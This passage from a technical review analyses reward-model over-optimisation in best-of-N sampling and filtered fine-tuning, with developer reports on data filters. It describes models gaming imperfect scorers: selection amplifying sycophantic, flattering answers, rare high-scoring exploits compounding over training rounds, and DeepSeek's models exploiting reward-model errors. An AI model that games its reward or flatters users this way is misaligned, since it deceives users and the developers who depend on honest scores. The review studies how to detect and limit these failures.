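| 0.1% | 2.38 | nearly 100% | about 0 |

The flaw is almost invisible at 10% but removes the whole gain at 0.1%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a realistic case, in which answers that flatter or agree with the user are over-represented among the highest-scoring answers. Choosing the best of N samples then makes such answers more common.

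If outputs had only one kind of flaw, an even stricter cut-off would start to select for quality again among the flawed outputs. This doesn't happen with heavy-tailed errors, because there are always rarer and larger errors at higher scores. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for selection that keeps everything scoring above a threshold t, as a filter does. If the errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of the kept outputs returns to the average before filtering as t rises, because extreme scores nearly always result from extreme errors. If the errors have a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit.

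Real quality usually has a limit, since an answer cannot be better than correct. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) analyse best-of-N sampling under such a limit in *Whether or Where?*. With independent normal errors in the scores, quality approaches its maximum as N grows. With Laplace errors, which have somewhat heavier tails, it levels off below the maximum, and with heavy-tailed errors it returns to the average of a random sample. Normal errors can also do harm if they are largest for the worst outputs, because bad outputs are then the most likely to get extreme scores. In one simulation where this happened, the scorer still had a ranking accuracy of 83%.

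Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. A 7-billion-parameter Starling model gave 16,000 generated texts scores that were roughly normally distributed, which suggests light-tailed errors, but this evidence is indirect because the errors themselves weren't measured. Gui and colleagues found that the spread of the highest scores predicted where best-of-N would fail no better than chance, and a Starling model of the same size was among their failures.

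### Over-optimisation under best-of-N sampling

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard of true quality. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then selected answers with a small model and scored them with the gold one. Under best-of-N sampling, the true reward followed

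$$R = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where KL is the divergence from the original model, and a and b depend on the reward model. True reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back at its starting value when d is twice as large, which means four times the divergence. They had chosen this formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data both reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance.

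The first formula shows that independent, normally distributed errors cannot produce a decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters to study how the best achievable result depends on the number of labelled comparisons, M. The scorers were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The peak true gain grew only as the square root of log M. For the smallest scorer, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M and 57.1% for a straight line in M.

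Their theory gives an upper limit on the true gain when quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{\mathrm{KL},\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Together with the earlier divergence of log(1/α) for an exact filter, this limit implies that a cut-off that keeps a tenth as many outputs needs about ten times as many comparisons to be worth using. Aouad and colleagues' best proven guarantee is weaker and would require about a hundred times as many.

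Results for reward models in use are more reassuring, except in programming. Gui and colleagues tested 13 of them on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt and known correct answers. In six of the 65 combinations, all involving programming, the top eighth of answers by score were worse than average. With one of these reward models, accuracy peaked when the highest-scoring of two answers was chosen and was 5.9 points lower when choosing from 32. With three others, the highest-scoring of 32 answers was 7.6 to 17.1 points less accurate than a random answer. Declines in other combinations could still appear with more than 32 answers. In the simulations, quality under one heavy-tailed error distribution was still rising at N = 512, although in theory it must eventually fall.

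### From selecting outputs to training on them

The best-of-N results apply almost directly to one round of filtered fine-tuning. If a developer trains a model on the highest-scoring of N outputs to each prompt, and the model fits them exactly, its outputs have the same average quality as the training set.

Further rounds of filtering and training can make the problem much worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-N returns only what the original model writes, so finding a rare exploit depends on its probability and the number of draws. If an exploit has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and always scores in the top 10%, choosing the best of ten samples returns it at most 0.1% of the time. If the developer trains on the top 10% and draws a new pool each round, a model that fits the selected samples exactly will produce the exploit ten times as often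 after each round, and after four rounds it will write almost nothing else. This compounding does not occur when every round filters the same fixed pool.

Gao and colleagues compared best-of-N with reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, as filtered fine-tuning does. They did not test filtered fine-tuning itself. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from the original for the same improvement, so the divergence at which true reward peaks under best-of-N is a poor guide to when a developer should stop training. When they plotted true reward against the reward model's score, the two methods produced similar curves, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

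*The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) tests how scoring errors affect filtered fine-tuning. All the models trained on 944 programming solutions, with the same number per problem, and each condition had eight training runs. Discarding three-quarters of every problem's correct solutions made no measurable difference, while letting in false positives at a 25% rate lowered accuracy on new problems by 1.58 points. These results favour a strict filter when it removes wrong solutions and leaves enough correct ones to fill the training set. A stricter filter does not help with errors the scorer cannot detect, because a loop that trains on accepted outputs removes only the detectable ones, as *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) argues.

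False positives make up a larger share of accepted answers on harder prompts. If a verifier accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones, about 1% of accepted answers are wrong when the model gets half its attempts right, but about half are wrong when it gets only 1% right. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives this effect and reports that human experts who rechecked accepted mathematics answers found more false positives where the model had needed more attempts. Sampling until every hard prompt meets its quota of accepted examples therefore raises the share of wrong answers in the training data.

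### The winner's curse in self-improvement loops

Scores can also mislead when a perfectly accurate scorer tests too few cases. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, study loops in which a language model rewrites its own instructions and the loop accepts or rejects each rewrite. The model's weights stay the same, so the study is only an analogy for filtered fine-tuning.

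In each generation, the model proposes four rewrites of the current instruction. The loop tests them on the same small selection set each time and, under the simplest rule, keeps the best rewrite if it beats the current instruction. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 held-out items. Their pre-registered study covered four combinations of model size and task, with eight runs per condition. It used two sizes of Qwen2.5 model and three tasks: classifying questions, classifying banking queries and solving grade-school mathematics.

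With only 16 selection items, the final selection score overstated held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, the overstatement shrank to between 1 and 5 points. On the banking task, loops with 16 items raised their selection scores by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6. A larger selection set also produced better instructions for question classification, raising the smaller model's held-out gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points. It did not produce better instructions for mathematics.

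The obvious remedy is a stricter rule for accepting changes. Hu and Tang compared three with the simple "greedy" rule:

| Rule | Condition for accepting the chosen rewrite | Held-out gain compared with greedy |
|---|---|---|
| McNemar test | Its advantage is statistically significant at the 5% level | 7.4 and 12.3 points lower on question classification |
| Bayes gate | Its expected gain is positive after a correction based on pilot runs | 2.1 points lower on average |
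| Select-then-confirm | It wins on one half of the items and again on the other | 1.6 points lower on average |

Both averages are for 16 items, and neither difference is statistically significant. Outside this study, Hu and Tang also used a published sequential test called PACE and thresholds tuned on pilot runs. Calibrated thresholds improved single decisions on fresh items, mainly by accepting fewer changes, but none of the rules they tested improved whole runs. One possible reason is that an instruction that scored high by luck is already hard to beat, so the greedy rule becomes stricter by itself.

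More test items reduce this kind of error, but no amount of extra sampling removes a reward model's consistent mistakes. ReST's selection of model versions by held-out reward is the closer parallel, because it can inflate the winning score in the same way.

### Retraining the scorer as the model moves

A reward model learns from the outputs of an earlier model. As the cut-off rises, the new model writes more of what was rare or absent in the reward model's training data. Gao and colleagues give the example that if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model learns to prefer them, and selection can then make answers longer than is useful.

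One remedy that needs no new labels is the reweighted retraining by Fannjiang and Listgarten mentioned earlier, which they call autofocusing. Each labelled example x_i gets the weight

$$w_i = \left(\frac{p_t(x_i)}{p_0(x_i)}\right)^{a}$$

where p_t is the current generator, p₀ is the distribution of the labelled data, and a is between 0 and 1. At a = 1, a few examples can dominate. If 10 of 1,000 examples have a weight of 100 and the others a weight of 1, the data is worth only about 39 equally weighted examples. Fannjiang and Listgarten used a = 0.2, which reduces a weight of 100 to 2.5 and raises that number to about 980.

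They tested the method on designing superconductors with a high critical temperature, the highest at which a material still superconducts. A model fitted to 21,263 known materials supplied the temperatures treated as true. They trained the scorers on simulated data based on the lower-scoring 80%, so the search had to go beyond familiar materials. The table gives the median true temperature of the scorer's top-rated designs and the scorer's typical error on them, both in kelvin and averaged over ten trials.

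| Search method | Temperature, fixed scorer | Temperature, retrained | Error, fixed scorer | Error, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CbAS | 51.5 | 76.4 | 17.2 | 12.9 |
| DbAS | 57.0 | 78.9 | 29.6 | 24.5 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 43.4 | 71.4 | 7.4 | 12.7 |
| Cross-entropy method | 34.5 | 67.0 | 148.3 | 29.4 |

Retraining improved the median for all six methods tested. With CbAS, which also keeps the generator near familiar designs, the chance that a top-rated design beat every training example rose from 0.11% to 3.78%. Under reward-weighted regression, the scorer's error grew even though the designs improved, probably because the search had moved further from the data.

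Autofocusing cannot supply information that the labels lack. In a simpler test, it made little difference when the labelled data was very uninformative or already covered the best region. It would also be hard to apply to long texts because the weights would vary enormously. If a model makes every token of a 500-token answer 1% more probable, the whole answer becomes about 145 times more probable.

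*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) retrains the scorer by adversarial training against the selection process. The paper reports that, on film reviews, the retrained scorer raised the win rate against human-written text from 28.4% to 38.2% with 16 samples, but only from 34.2% to 36.8% with 128.

### Fresh labels and early stopping

New human ratings of the latest outputs supply the missing information, but collecting them costs money. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) used a 7-billion-parameter model in place of human raters. In each of four rounds, they labelled new outputs, retrained the reward model and ran reinforcement learning again. The gap between measured and true reward narrowed each time, though most of the improvement came in the first three rounds and some over-optimisation remained. Training the reward model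 on the labels from all rounds worked best.

Restarting from the original model in every round was the most reliable choice. Models that continued from the latest version often failed to recover from over-optimisation, even with a better reward model. ReST also continues from the latest version, so it may have the same problem, although Wolf and colleagues used a different training method and a model of only 410 million parameters.

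Early stopping limits the damage from reward error without changing the scorer. In reinforcement learning runs by Gao and colleagues, a penalty on divergence had the same effect on true reward as stopping sooner. Human ratings of ReST's translations showed that the selection score is a poor guide to when to stop. Gui and colleagues used known correct answers to choose a limit on N, then tested it on separate data. Compared with always taking the best of 32, the limit raised accuracy by 9.2 points in the six combinations where high scores were misleading, and by 0.9 points across all 65 combinations.

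A small independent check can correct the average bias, but finding the peak requires a large one. In Hu and Tang's loops with 16 selection items, scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 unused items removed the average overstatement and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. Detecting a change of a few points would take several hundred items. A developer who also wants to retrain the reward model needs a second set of labels, because ratings used to train the model no longer provide an independent check.

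## What model developers report about their own filters

Filtered fine-tuning is now routine in building language models, and Gurung and colleagues cite the Qwen, Kimi and GLM families as examples. Lambert, in *Rejection Sampling*, describes it as widely used but poorly documented. The published accounts of the Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM models do not appear to include a reward cut-off that rises from one stage to the next. Developers more often keep the filtering rule the same and change the model that writes the outputs, the difficulty of the prompts or the sampling temperature.

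### Five versions of Llama 2-Chat

Meta developed Llama 2-Chat, released in 2023, in five successive versions. For each version, the developers sampled K answers to every prompt from the latest model, scored them with their best reward model at the time and trained on the highest-scoring answer. In the last versions, they followed this with PPO. They sampled only from the largest, 70-billion-parameter model and trained the smaller ones on its selected answers.

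As with RAFT's top-fraction rule, the score needed for selection would usually rise as the model improved. But Meta also retrained the reward model as new human ratings came in, so scores from different versions are not comparable.

Meta trained each model up to the third version only on samples from the one before. The models improved overall but lost some abilities, and the third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming lines. Meta then began adding the best samples from all earlier versions, and reports considerable gains without giving figures. It appears to have restarted from the base model each time, which could explain the losses, since the new model had few other ways to learn a skill missing from the latest samples.

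Samples from earlier model versions probably score lower on average, so a rising cut-off would tend to remove the examples that Meta found it needed. This is only indirect evidence against raising the cut-off, because Meta noticed the problem by reading poems and did not test different cut-offs.

The best sampling temperature also changed during training. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3 worked best for drawing 10 to 100 answers, and Meta concluded that developers need to readjust the temperature as they go. Zeng and colleagues' search also moved towards higher temperatures. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), however, reports that Meta moved away from high temperatures for its next model's multilingual data. It tried random temperatures between 0.2 and 1 in early rounds but used 0.6 in the last, because high temperatures sometimes made the model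 switch languages unnecessarily.

### Correctness as the usual cut-off

For reasoning tasks and agent tasks, in which a model operates software, most developers keep an output if it is correct. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a single round of filtering between two stages of reinforcement learning. The developers sampled several answers to each prompt from the model produced by the first stage and kept those that were correct and readable. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) and *GLM-4.5* (2025) describe similar filters, as do two papers on agents, *Marathoner* (2026) and *MintAct* (2026).

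| Report | Source of the outputs | Outputs per prompt | Main rule | Examples kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | The model after its first reinforcement learning stage | Several | Correct and readable | About 600,000 |
| *Qwen3 Technical Report* | QwQ-32B, an earlier reasoning model | N, with no value given | Correct, without repetition, guessing or mixed languages | A selected subset |
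| *GLM-4.5* | Specialist models | Four, in a test on harder prompts | Correct, or approved by a reward model if the question is subjective | Millions |
| *Marathoner* | Kimi K3 | One with each of three agent programs | Passes every unit test | About 41,000 |
| *MintAct* | A specialist for each type of task | One, or four for visual tools | Successful, according to a vision-language model | About 90,000 |

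In most of these cases, one model learns from the outputs of another. A developer who does this only once has no later stage at which to raise the cut-off. The right-or-wrong rules also leave no room to raise it. In *Marathoner*, the number of successful attempts with each program was about a quarter of the number of tasks. The developers could have used the share of tests passed as a graded reward, but they counted anything short of a perfect result as a failure.

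*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), on a model for physical tasks, includes an explicit reward threshold. The developers set it separately for each type of task and applied it once, between two stages of reinforcement learning. They also favoured questions on which the accepted answers agreed, and ended up with about a million examples.

DeepSeek has moved away from the reward models that usually supply graded scores. It avoided learned reward models for R1's reasoning tasks because, in large training runs, the models being trained had exploited the reward models' errors. For the same reason, it used rewards based on human preferences for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning. By *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it had also stopped using conventional reward models for hard-to-verify tasks and instead had a language model judge outputs against written criteria.

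DeepSeek-V4 also combines the skills of more than ten specialist models without filtering. Instead, the new model generates its own outputs and learns to match the specialists' probabilities for each next token. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a similar final step, although its developers still filter data for earlier training steps.

### Harder prompts as training progresses

Several developers make the prompts harder while keeping the same standard for answers. The GLM-4.5 developers discarded the half of their prompts with the shortest responses, treating length as a sign of difficulty. Results in mathematics and science improved by 2% to 4%, and sampling four responses to each remaining prompt added another 1% to 2%. In reinforcement learning, they switched partway through to problems that the model had failed in all 8 attempts but solved at least once in 512. A small test model kept improving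 after the switch, while one that stayed on moderately difficult problems levelled off.

Other teams select for difficulty only once. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes keeping problems that baseline models rarely solved, and the GLM-5 developers kept only the mathematics and science problems that challenged their previous model.

*Aryabhata* (2025), which presents a model for mathematics questions in Indian entrance exams, describes a schedule for fine-tuning on filtered data. The developers sampled four solutions to each question and kept about 350,000 correct ones, covering around 100,000 questions. They trained first on questions where all four solutions were correct, then gradually added those with three, two and one. They credit this order with steadier early training and better results on hard problems. A rising reward cut-off tends to do the opposite, removing hard questions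 over time.

Gradual schedules do not always help. The GLM-4.5 developers tried raising the maximum output length in stages during reinforcement learning, and the model did worse than one trained with the full 64,000-token limit from the start. Earlier fine-tuning had already taught the model to write outputs that long. The shorter limits undid some of this training, and the final stage did not fully restore it. A loose early cut-off could do similar harm to a model that is already good at a task, by training it on outputs worse than its best.

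### Strict filters that removed useful examples

The clearest case of over-filtering comes from Llama 3. Earlier versions of the model scored programming examples, giving one point for correct code and one for good style, and Meta kept only those with both points. Benchmark results got worse, mainly because the filter removed too many examples with difficult prompts. Meta kept the standard but revised some of the hardest examples until they passed. This restored the balance between quality and difficulty, which raising the cut-off alone cannot do. Meta also tried filtering for tool use but dropped it because it brought no gains.

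A filter can also change a model's behaviour by favouring one kind of example. In *CacheRL* (2026), GPT-5 graded 1,527 example interactions for a tool-using agent, and 673 scored at least 3 out of 5. When the developers trained only on those 673, the share of cases where the model used tools fell from 83% to 52%. Adding 3,689 older examples restored tool use and raised the validation reward from 0.432 to 0.607. The score threshold may not have caused the fall, because the graded examples came from a set already limited to five tool calls each. The 673 selected examples averaged 1.5 calls, compared with 8.1 in the older data.

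Some developers limit such imbalances directly. For a weather-reporting agent, the *Zephyrus-R1* (2026) team kept at most two successful attempts per question, preferring those with fewer errors and fewer turns. The *MintAct* developers had about 37,800 successful mobile phone examples and 7,000 web examples. They gave each of four task types a quarter of the training, so each web example counted about five times as much as a mobile one.

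### Missing comparisons

Developers' reports describe real training at a scale that few academic groups can afford, but they seldom isolate the effect of a filter. *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) compares training with and without an extra round of filtering. With the extra round, the average mathematics score rose from 60.37 to 62.24, but that version also had a second phase of reinforcement learning. Even in Chaudhry's controlled experiment, the version trained in three rounds took more optimiser steps than the single-round version, so new pools may not account for all of the three-round version's 3.2-point lead.

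*KARL* (2026), a paper on a search agent, acknowledges that its developers never measured the effect of one of their quality filters. In the first of two rounds, 1,218 of 13,882 questions (8.8%) passed all the filters. The share rose to 16.2% in the second round, but the developers had dropped that quality filter by then, so the two figures are not comparable.

Lambert suggests training a second model on randomly chosen outputs from the same pool as a simple control. If the model trained on the best-scoring outputs does no better than this one, the reward model is not adding useful information. Developers have little reason to publish schedules they tried and abandoned, so the lack of rising cut-offs in their reports does not show that the idea fails.

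### Reward, variety and volume in EvolveSearch

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *EvolveSearch*, alternated reinforcement learning with filtered fine-tuning to train a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching the web. In each iteration, the model made 16 attempts at each of 8,000 new questions during reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues then selected examples with three rules:

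1. Keep attempts with a reward of at least 0.7.
2. For each question, keep only the attempt with the most tool calls.
3. Combine these with attempts from earlier iterations, and keep the 2,000 with the most tool calls.

They fine-tuned the original model on the result and used it to start the next iteration.

The reward was 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 for anything else. The cut-off of 0.7 therefore selected only correct answers, and a cut-off of 0.9 would have selected the same ones. The third rule, however, creates a threshold that can rise. Because the pool grows while the number kept stays at 2,000, the number of tool calls needed to be selected can only stay the same or go up. The trained models searched more from one iteration to the next, although reinforcement learning may also have contributed.

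After three iterations, the model averaged 76.2% on four benchmarks similar to its training data and 53.7% on three others. Reinforcement learning alone, on the same questions, gave 73.8% and 53.2%. When Zhang and colleagues removed the rules one at a time, with 2,000 examples in every run, results got worse each time. This supports using all three rules together but does not show how strict each should be.

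Zhang and colleagues also trained on 4,000 to 16,000 examples without selecting for tool calls, and average scores on the familiar benchmarks stayed between 75.2% and 75.6%. They conclude that quality matters more than quantity, but this test varied only the quantity. They also applied the same reinforcement learning after every run, which may have evened out differences between the training sets.

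### Broad and strict filtering in ZGCM-1

*ZGCM-1* (2026) compares three levels of filtering for an open model with 7 billion parameters. The developers fine-tuned the same base model on three versions of one dataset, using the same training procedure and tests. The first version had only basic checks of format and structure. The second left out examples that a quality review had marked for deletion or further checking, and the third kept only those that passed the strictest checks of quality, style and usefulness.

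| Test | Basic checks, 2.08 million examples | Broad filter, 1.83 million | Strict filter, 1.15 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 72.64 | 71.20 | 71.94 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 74.12 | 77.63 | 75.43 |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 58.49 | 65.08 | 68.59 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.63 | 70.60 | 71.50 |
| Programming (HumanEval+) | 73.78 | 65.00 | 67.56 |
| Programming (MBPP+) | 55.03 | 58.36 | 57.94 |
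| Mean | 67.78 | 67.98 | 68.83 |

The developers' conclusion that quality matters more than volume depends heavily on BBH, where the strict filter scored 10.1 points higher than the basic checks. Without BBH, the least filtered data has the highest mean, with 69.6 for the basic checks, 68.6 for the broad filter and 68.9 for the strict one. The strict filter's lead over the broad one also shrinks from 0.85 points to 0.3, which is small enough to be due to chance. A safer conclusion is that removing 45% of the examples did little harm on average, helped reasoning and hurt one of the two programming tests. The data came from public datasets and other models rather than from ZGCM-1 itself, and each model trained with a single level of filtering.

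The ZGCM-1 developers also used a graded score to choose software engineering examples. From 277,298 candidates, they took the 30,000 with the highest scores, with a limit of 800 from any one code repository. The lowest and median scores among those chosen were both 97. At least half of the selected examples therefore scored exactly 97, and any higher cut-off would have removed all of those.
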